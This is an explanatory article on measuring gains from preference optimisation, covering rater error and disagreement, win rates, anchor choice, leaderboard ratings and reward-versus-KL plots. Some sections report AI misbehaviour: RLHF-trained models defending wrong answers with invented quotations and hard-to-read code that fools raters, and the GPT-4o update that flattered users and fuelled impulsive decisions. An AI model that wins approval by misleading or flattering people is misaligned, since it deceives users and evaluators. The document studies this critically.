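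Random errors shrink a margin but don't reverse it, as long as raters are right more often than not. Random errors in training labels affect reward models similarly. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models on them. Most of the models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%.

#### Asking the same person twice

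Two people can disagree because one made an error or because their opinions differ. Asking one person the same question twice comes closer to isolating error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of chatbot responses, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The sample is tiny, and the 68% counts a switch to "about the same" as a disagreement. Still, people evidently contradict themselves quite often, which differences in taste between people can't explain.

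People were less consistent when their preference was weak. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had originally called "much better", but only 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". If the formula applies here, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 2.1 at the first rate and 5.8 at the second. A policy with a small gain is likely to produce many close pairs, so an average agreement rate probably understates how many extra judgments are needed to detect that gain. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences. This gives a cleaner dataset, but an evaluator who did the same when looking for a small improvement would discard many of the judgments that contain it.

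Wu doubts that raters have stable preferences. Wu asked participants to pick the better of two responses and then justify their choice. On one trial in five, the page displayed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One praised a response for "specific and accurate information" moments after picking the other one. Wu concludes that people construct their preferences when asked, which would produce structured errors that averaging can't remove.

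The swaps are limited evidence against trusting raters' votes, and better evidence against trusting their written explanations. Each swap came after the real choice, and the page showed only one response, with nothing to compare it to. The experiment therefore tested whether people remember a choice and stand by it, and a person can forget a sensible choice between two unfamiliar paragraphs.

Automatic estimates of label error need similar care. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a program that flags suspicious labels in five preference datasets. The program flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which consists of answers from Reddit. A flag may only mean that the program couldn't predict the label from the text, so the 48% can't be taken as the share of labels that are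 wrong.

### When raters want different things

An agreement rate of 73% could also arise without any errors, if everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. The split pairs would reflect differences in taste and have no correct verdict.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often raters disagree about which response is better. They obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five people scoring each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters had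 strong preferences on opposite sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Three of the researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
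| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether a response is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model can do | 4% | 4% |

One prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and sensible people could prefer either response.

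Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes by raters, but their method doesn't fully support this. Each of their ten categories gives a reason for disagreeing, and none covers a rater who was tired or clicked the wrong button. If a rater made such a mistake on a pair with one long response and one short one, a reader looking for causes would probably attribute the disagreement to length. Given how often people contradict themselves when retested, a fair amount of the disagreement must be noise. But noise is unlikely to explain the pairs in which raters held strong and opposite views.

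Standard reward models don't reliably distinguish pairs that divide raters from pairs on which they agree. On HelpSteer2, one such model scored the better response 1.57 points higher on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 0.86 points higher when most raters called the pair a tie. When raters strongly disagreed, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than for ties. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small reward gap could identify divisive pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models they trained to predict a spread of scores for each response, instead of a single number, scored between 0.58 and 0.65. The text therefore contains some information about which pairs will divide people, but standard training doesn't capture it. As a result, a policy trained against a standard reward model can receive a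 large reward for responses that only one group of raters prefers.

#### What an average can hide

An overall win rate can also hide disagreement between groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which English-speaking users prefer one model 80% of the time and Spanish-speaking users prefer the other 80% of the time. If 54% of the votes come from English speakers, the first model's overall win rate is 52.4%. An evaluator would see a small gain that takes thousands of judgments to confirm, while missing a large gain for English speakers and a large loss for Spanish speakers, either of which a few dozen judgments from that group would detect. The overall winner also depends on the mix of voters. If Spanish speakers had supplied 54% of the votes, the same model would have lost with 47.6%.

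Real divisions between users are milder. Khalaf and colleagues split the votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall but did considerably worse with users of some languages.

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk to pairs of anonymous models and choose a winner. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model, Magistral Medium, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to study participants, so they have an interest in the finding that preferences depend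 on who is asked.

Ranks exaggerate such differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate and could swap places by chance. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have changed the ranks about as much between ethnic or political groups as between age groups, and the extra movement between age groups is probably real.

More judgments help with this problem if the evaluator knows which groups to look for. Each group needs its own sample, so four groups with small margins would need about 4,200 judgments each. The problem is harder when the groups differ in something like a taste for long answers, which people of any age or language can share. An evaluator would have to collect enough judgments from each person to learn that person's taste before grouping people by it.

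### Errors that most raters share

The formula for random error assumed that raters err equally often in both directions. Suppose instead that they wrongly reject the new policy's response with probability $e_1$ when it is better, and wrongly choose it with probability $e_0$ when it is worse. The observed win rate becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-e_0-e_1)\,\delta + \frac{e_0-e_1}{2}$$

The last term is unrelated to quality. Suppose the policy has learned a habit that impresses people, so that raters choose its response in 20% of the comparisons where it is worse and reject it in only 15% of those where it is better. Its win rate will then be 52.5% even though $\delta$ is zero. A test with 4,200 judgments would very probably find a significant improvement, and a test with 42,000 would almost certainly find one.

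#### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether preference training teaches models to win approval for wrong answers. The researchers chose two tasks with answer keys so that they could compare human approval with correctness. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers applied RLHF to the models, then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct. Raters had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

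| | Passages, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | Passages, reward model made for the task | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The raters had not reduced their effort. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, using invented quotations and statistics or internally consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that raters wrote.

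An evaluator with only the approval figures, which is the usual position with open-ended text, would have reported a solid success.

How often ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people is a separate question. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and reran part of it. They found that the training program had cut the passages so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a policy can't learn to be right and earns reward only by sounding right. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

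Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer language model that could take in the full passages, gave those passages to both models, and let the language model reason before answering. With a reward model trained on general human preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Most of the gain disappeared when they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, so the missing text was a large part of the problem.

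This seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it covers only one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Wen's raters did have the passage in front of them, and they approved more wrong answers. Wen's study therefore still shows that a model can raise its approval without improving, and that people checking answers under time pressure may not notice. It is now very weak evidence of how much of a typical reported gain is illusory.

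*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the same conclusion as Wen's experiment. RLHF raised the proportion of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the study's benchmarks, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements.

#### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

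OpenAI's ChatGPT update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that these ratings can favour agreeable responses.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's usual automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version while the rest keep the old one, the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide a launch tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

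OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how large the preference was or how strongly the data supported it. But the company described the signal as positive, and nothing in its account suggests that a larger test would have reversed the result.

Users in this episode may have misjudged the responses, as Wen's raters did. Or they may have judged them correctly by their own standards, because a flattering reply is pleasant to receive, and OpenAI was wrong to treat that brief pleasure as a measure of quality. OpenAI leaned towards the second explanation in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If that explanation is right, more careful users wouldn't help much. The evaluator would have to ask a different question, or ask it weeks later.

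### Better raters and better conditions

One could reply that these objections apply to hurried, unaided raters, and that evaluators could train raters, give them more time or help them check. Wen and colleagues list the time limit as a limitation of their study and say they did not compare raters of different ability.

Time and expertise don't seem to be enough to make human preferences reliable. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared a model's work with that of a human expert in their own occupation. They spent an average of 109 minutes on each review but agreed only 71% of the time, slightly less than the people in the datasets that Shen and colleagues cite. When other experts re-examined a sample of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings. However, the tasks had taken a professional nearly seven hours on average, so 109 minutes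 may not be as long for a review as it sounds.

The wording of instructions also affects how much annotators agree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. Its own study used ten annotators selected for their record of good work and found a similar drop of 0.07. Training everyone on one set of instructions would avoid this inconsistency, but it would also build any bias in that wording into the judgments.

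The evidence for help with checking is better, at least for facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, compares ways of relabelling preference pairs that people had already verified. On objective tasks, people working without language-model tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time, and a process that combined language models with human guidance matched them 87% of the time. On subjective tasks, the figures were 76% and 77%. If the verified labels are correct and the errors random, the improvement on objective tasks would cut the number of judgments needed by about 30%, and the improvement on subjective tasks would cut it by only 7%. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the team that ran the comparison also produced the verified labels and may have built its own habits into them.

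The highest agreement comes from asking a narrower question. *MKA* (2026) asked experts whether a piece of professional work met individual criteria, such as containing a particular fact or figure, and any two of them agreed 99.8% of the time, which leaves almost no random error. But the study had first filtered the criteria to keep substantive requirements about facts, quantities and structure. This excluded much of what people disagree about when they compare whole responses, such as whether an answer is too long or a little too eager to please.

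Experienced testers may be better than checklists or crowds at sensing that something is wrong with a model, as a few of OpenAI's testers did with a version of GPT-4o that the company later withdrew. The testers didn't quantify their concern, and OpenAI hasn't reported how often such hunches are wrong. After the withdrawal, it promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

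## The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath ask what an evaluator can conclude from preference data alone, without an answer key or any other standard for a good response. They set two conditions that a score for a language model should meet, and prove that only the win rate and some close variants meet both.

### Two conditions and what follows from them

The condition called preference-consistency applies to the simplest test, with one prompt $x$, a policy that always responds with $y$, and an anchor that always responds with $y_0$. The policy's score must be higher when raters are more likely to prefer $y$ to $y_0$, so it must have the form $h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)$, where $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Without this condition, a policy could score higher by writing the response that people like less.

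Prevalence-consistency requires each response to count in proportion to how often the policy writes it. If a policy behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B the other 70%, its score must be 0.3 times A's score plus 0.7 times B's. The same rule applies to the mix of prompts and to the anchor's responses.

The proof is short. Any policy is a mixture of simpler policies that each give one fixed response to every prompt, and one can break up the prompts and the anchor in the same way. By prevalence-consistency, the overall score is therefore a weighted average over every combination of prompt, response and anchor response. Preference-consistency settles the score of each combination. Putting the two together gives

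$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{anchor}}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Several popular metrics can be good even when a policy's win rate is very low. For example, a policy would have perfect ranking accuracy if it ranked every preference pair in a dataset correctly, but it could still usually generate a third response that is worse than either and never appears in the data. The DPO loss has the same defect, so Zhang and Ranganath advise developers who train with DPO to choose between checkpoints by win rate.

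The argument depends mostly on prevalence-consistency, which requires the score to be an average. This rules out scoring a policy by its median result or by its result on the type of prompt it handles worst. A developer who worries mainly about rare, terrible replies might reasonably want a score of the second kind, and the theorem gives no reason to reject it beyond the condition itself. But the developer can compute a separate win rate for each type of prompt without violating either condition.

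### Which win rate?

The theorem leaves $h$ open, and the choice matters. The ordinary win rate values every percentage point equally. With $h = \log$, going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 50% to 100%, so the score punishes a policy heavily for responses that almost nobody prefers. With the logit, $h(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, differences near 0% and near 100% both count for more than differences in the middle. (If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the logit version is the policy's average reward minus a constant.)

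Consider three invented policies, tested on two equally common prompts against the same anchor. The best score in each column is in bold.

| Policy | Preferred on prompt 1 | Preferred on prompt 2 | Win rate | Log version | Logit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | **−0.51** | 0.41 |
| B | 90% | 35% | **62.5%** | −0.58 | 0.79 |
| C | 99% | 10% | 54.5% | −1.16 | **1.20** |

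Each version ranks a different policy first. But Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a policy that always gives the highest-reward response would come first on every version and against every anchor. Real policies don't always give that response, so the versions can rank them differently.

The ordinary win rate is preferable in practice because it can be estimated from a single vote on each pair of responses. Each vote is a 0 or a 1, and the average of the votes is an unbiased estimate of the average win probability. The other versions transform each pair's probability before averaging, and a single vote can't stand in for that probability because the logarithm of a lost vote is minus infinity. An evaluator would have to collect many votes on every pair or trust a model's estimate of the probability.

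### The anchor sets the sensitivity

The conditions treat all anchors alike, but some anchors can make a real gain very hard to detect. Suppose training improves a policy by 0.2 on the reward scale for every prompt. If raters compare the new policy directly with the old one, they prefer the new one in $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55.0%, of judgments. Detecting that margin over 50% with 90% power takes $2.63/0.0498^2$, or about 1,060, judgments.

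Now suppose the evaluator tests each policy separately against an anchor that is 3 reward units stronger than the old policy. The old policy wins $\sigma(-3) = 4.7\%$ of its judgments and the new one $\sigma(-2.8) = 5.7\%$. To compare two separately measured win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of judgments for each policy is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{10.5 \times (0.045+0.054)}{0.0099^2} \approx 10{,}600$$

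The two policies together need about 21,000 judgments, 20 times as many as the direct comparison. Votes against a very strong anchor are less noisy because both policies nearly always lose, but the difference between their win rates shrinks faster than the noise does.

| Anchor's lead over the old policy | Old policy's win rate | New policy's win rate | Judgments per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 2,100 |
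| 1 | 26.9% | 31.0% | 2,560 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 14.2% | 4,640 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 10,600 |

An anchor that is 3 units weaker is no better, at about 12,800 judgments per policy.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had model judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark that normally uses a fixed anchor. They then measured how well using each model as the only anchor reproduced the ranking from the full set of comparisons. The best and worst models made the poorest anchors. With one of the judges, the reported rank correlations imply that the ranking based on o3, the strongest model in the set, ordered 21 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the full ranking, compared with only 5 for the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a middling model.

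This is because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose gives little information about which is better. Even with a five-point verdict that distinguishes clear losses from slight ones, only 45% of prompts separated the average pair of models when o3 was the anchor, compared with 61% for the best anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate the two, a one-sided test needs 617 such prompts for 80% power. That requires 1,012 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

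They recommend avoiding an outside anchor where possible, so someone testing a new training method against a similar existing one should compare the two directly. This suits preference optimisation well, since the natural comparison is with the model before training or the same model trained with the older method.

### From head-to-head results to a single rating

With dozens of models, direct comparisons of every pair become expensive, and readers want one list anyway. Public leaderboards therefore fit the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes at once. Each model gets one score, and the fitting program looks for the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. The leaderboard then stretches the scores to a scale resembling chess ratings:

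$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

On this scale, which *RSI Arena* (2026) also uses for its ratings, a model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of votes. A reward gain of 0.2 corresponds to about 35 points.

A single score per model cannot show which models beat which. Suppose model A beats both B and C with 52.5% of the votes each time, while B beats C with 73.1%. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks models by their total wins, so B comes first with 47.5 + 73.1 = 120.6 against A's 52.5 + 52.5 = 105, even though A beat both B and C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) constructs a reversal of this kind and attributes it to raters' attention. Raters easily notice what is wrong with C when they see it next to B, but miss the equally real difference between C and A.

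A rating also loses information about closely related models, which are the ones that matter for preference optimisation. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. When voters compared two versions of one model, the votes were more lopsided than the ratings implied, as if the rating gap were 1.37 times as large (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their records against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because closely related models share most of their quirks, so raters choose based on the few details that differ. Taste plays a larger part when the models are unrelated.

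A developer who judges an update by its leaderboard rating will therefore tend to underestimate how often the new version beats the old one. At a multiplier of 1.37, a rating gap that implies a 55% win rate corresponds to a real win rate of 57%, and the number of decisive judgments needed falls from 1,060 to about 570. The saving may be smaller in practice. When Bakshi and colleagues fixed the ratings using only votes between unrelated models, the best multiplier for related models in newer releases was about 1.1, which gives about 880 judgments. Related models also tie more often, in 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models.

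Collecting more votes against other opponents doesn't remove this error. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, the estimated win rate between two siblings stayed 2.5 points off no matter how many of these votes they added. About 260 direct votes between the siblings reduced the typical error to 3 points, and more direct votes reduced it further.

#### Removing two votes

The top of a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and then refitted the ratings exactly. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

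In both votes, the second-placed version lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a disproportionate effect on Bradley-Terry ratings. If the ratings give a model a 95% chance of beating an opponent, a loss pulls on its rating 19 times as hard as a win.

| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
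| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier because experts judged its carefully designed prompts. The basketball result points to a simpler explanation, the size of the gap between scores. The winner of a basketball game doesn't depend on anyone's taste, yet removing a tiny share of games also changes the leader, because the top two teams are close. Huang and colleagues themselves report that fragility depends on this gap.

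Applied to a plain win rate, the same test measures the size of the lead. A policy that wins 52.5% of 4,200 judgments has 210 more wins than losses, so removing 210 of its wins, or 5% of the votes, erases the lead. With 42,000 judgments the figure is still 5%, although the evidence for a real difference is overwhelming. The removable share is twice the win rate's margin over 50%. The Chatbot Arena result is good evidence that the top two models were practically tied, which is a good reason not to announce a winner, but it is weak evidence that the votes themselves were bad.

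### Separability with confidence

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the original Arena-Hard, proposed "separability with confidence" as a measure of how well a benchmark tells models apart. It is the percentage of model pairs whose scores have 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap, with the intervals calculated by resampling the judgments many times. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the 190 pairs, while MT-Bench separated 22.6%.

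The measure is useful for comparing benchmarks on one set of models, but its value depends heavily on that set. Li and colleagues justify it by the need to compare checkpoints from a single training run, but they test it on 20 different models from several companies. A benchmark could separate nearly all of those models and still fail to detect a 0.2 gain in reward.

Requiring intervals not to overlap is also stricter than an ordinary significance test. If two scores have equal, independent standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant when they are 2.8 apart. Some pairs that count as unseparated therefore differ significantly.

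High separability doesn't mean that a benchmark ranks models correctly. A judge that always chose the longer response would also separate models well. Li and colleagues therefore report a second measure, which scores each pair of models +1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the pair and agree on the winner, −1 if both separate it but disagree, and 0 if either fails to separate it. Arena-Hard averaged 90.9% and MT-Bench 26.6%. Because this measure relies on human votes, any flaws in those votes also affect it.

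### If preferences are not the whole truth

The theorem assumes that preference data are the only source of information about quality. A win rate based on the raters in Wen's experiment would have shown progress even though correctness barely changed. An evaluator who also has an answer key, or expert testers with doubts, has information that the theorem leaves out. Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge this when they describe other metrics as relying on assumptions from outside the data. Their result makes those assumptions explicit but gives no reason to think they are false.

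A defender of the win rate can reply that the theorem is about how to summarise judgments and does not specify whose to collect. This reply works when better judges are available, but it helps little when every available judge shares the same fault.

### Circular preferences

People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without anybody being confused. Suppose one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. One rater can also produce a cycle by attending to a different quality in each comparison, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds test data this way, from responses that each beat another on a different quality. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues similarly that models' own choices can look circular because they pool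 several individually consistent orderings.

The theorem still holds, since neither condition rules out cycles. But when preferences are cyclic, judging an update by its win rate against a third model, the anchor, may give the wrong answer. Suppose the new policy beats the old one 55% of the time, the old one beats the anchor 55% of the time, and the anchor beats the new one 55% of the time. Training has then lowered the win rate against the anchor from 55% to 45%, even though the new policy beats the old one. Collecting more judgments will not resolve this disagreement between the two comparisons.

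How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. However, one cycle among thousands of responses would hardly affect an average over all of them.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare three models' responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval. Its preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from random choices. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

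Most of this disappears when an evaluator averages over prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders. The ranking still changed with the anchor, because the win rates were consistent in direction but not in size. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings raised one measure of rank agreement with Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3%.

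Human votes show much the same pattern. Xing found a circular component in Chatbot Arena votes that was larger than sampling noise could explain, so no single score per model can fit them exactly. Bakshi and colleagues found that allowing for circular preferences gave almost no improvement in predicting votes that weren't used to fit the model. In a smaller set of Arena data, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found violations of several stricter consistency conditions, but GPT-4 beat every other model in the set. Circularity at the level of whole models appears to be real but small.

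A direct comparison of a new policy with an old one involves only one pair, so it doesn't depend on consistency. A developer who chains such results does depend on it, because even if each of ten updates beats the one before it, the tenth may not beat the first. An occasional direct test against a much older version would catch the problem.

### How often, but not by how much

A win rate counts wins without measuring their size. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the win rate into a reward gap, but only by assuming that larger differences in quality produce more lopsided votes. Xing points out that a vote can split evenly because two responses are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that raters don't notice. In a separate experiment on visual comparisons, response times gave information about the size of a difference that single choices did not, so timing might help distinguish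 these two cases.

Another remedy is to ask raters, or model judges, how much better the winner is. In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a test that used their judges' graded verdicts needed 930 prompts to detect a small difference with a typical anchor, about 19% fewer than the 1,143 needed when the test used only the direction of each verdict. The gain from human grades may be smaller, since people in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest repeated their "slightly better" choices much less reliably than their "much better" ones. Grades also fall outside the theorem, which covers only data on which response won.

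Evaluators disagree about how to count ties, the simplest kind of grade. Suppose a policy wins 33 judgments, loses 27 and ties 40. Its win rate is 55% if the evaluator drops the ties, and 53% if each tie counts as half a win. The evidence is equally strong either way, because the six-win lead and the 60 decisive votes determine how significant the result is. Lee likewise argues that modelling ties can't make a preference easier to detect than it is from the decisive votes. Two published win rates may therefore differ by a couple of points only because the evaluators treated ties differently.

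A tie also doesn't necessarily mean that two models are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30% to 40% of votes in three arena datasets were draws, and that ratings predicted later votes slightly better when draws were excluded from the rating calculation. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but the gap between the models' ratings made little difference. Together with the high tie rate between related models, this suggests that ties mostly result from easy prompts or similar responses.

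A tie can also mean that both responses failed. In the arena votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 18.7% were ordinary ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". A win rate can't distinguish a policy that matches a good opponent from one that matches a poor one, so a developer who needs to know whether responses are good enough has to ask that separately. But the answers may drift. Changes in prompts, models and the site's interface explain only part of the rise in "both are bad" votes, and the study attributes the rest to judges' rising standards. A head-to-head vote largely avoids this drift because the same person judges both responses at the same time.

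## The case for measuring reward against distance from the starting model

A vote counts the same whether the winning response was slightly better or far better. A reward model gives each response a number, so an evaluator can average the differences between two policies' scores instead of counting wins. Researchers who measure gains this way usually plot average reward against the KL divergence from the reference model, because a policy can raise its score by moving further from where it started, but moving too far can make its responses worse.

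### What a vote leaves out

Suppose a new policy scores 0.1 higher than the old one on average, and the difference varies between prompts along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer the new policy in 52.07% of comparisons, and detecting the gain with 90% power would take about 6,200 votes. An evaluator who could read the scores directly would need far fewer prompts:

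$$n \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2 \times 1^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}050$$

Only part of this sixfold reduction comes from knowing the size of each difference. If raters always chose the higher-scoring response, they would pick the new policy 54% of the time, and about 1,660 votes would be enough. Ignoring the size of each difference therefore requires 1.6 times as many comparisons. The remaining factor of 3.7 comes from random error in people's votes. A reward model avoids that error because it gives the same response the same score every time, but it can be consistently wrong.

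Graded scores can also show changes that pass/fail verdicts miss. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats a model judge's pass/fail verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. If every score moves proportionally further from the cutoff, no verdict changes. Cole constructed 14 such shifts for a judge that applied seven criteria to mathematics and science answers. None showed up in the pass/fail verdicts, but all 14 did when the judge had three grades.

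### Making scores comparable

Because Bradley-Terry training uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero.

The size of a reward point is arbitrary too. Sun and colleagues note that it depends on how much raters' biases vary. If careful raters prefer one response to another 73.1% of the time, the formula gives a reward gap of 1.0. Raters whose biases vary twice as much would prefer the same response 62.2% of the time, for a gap of 0.5. A gain of 1.0 on one reward model and 0.5 on another may be the same improvement, so comparing the raw scores would be a mistake.

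An evaluator can remove both problems by testing the policy and the reference model on the same prompts. Subtracting one score from the other cancels each prompt's zero, and dividing by the standard deviation of the reference model's scores cancels the scale. With $n$ prompts, the standardised reward gain is

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\bar r_{\text{policy}}(x_i) - \bar r_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}{s_{\text{ref}}}$$

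Each $\bar r$ is an average over several responses to the prompt, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is how far the reference model's scores for a prompt typically fall from their average. In the invented example below, two reward models score the same responses.

| Prompt | Model A: reference → policy | Difference | Model B: reference → policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 → 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 → 7.4 | 2.4 |
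| 2 | −1.0 → −0.8 | 0.2 | 12.0 → 12.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.0 | −3.0 → −3.0 | 0.0 |
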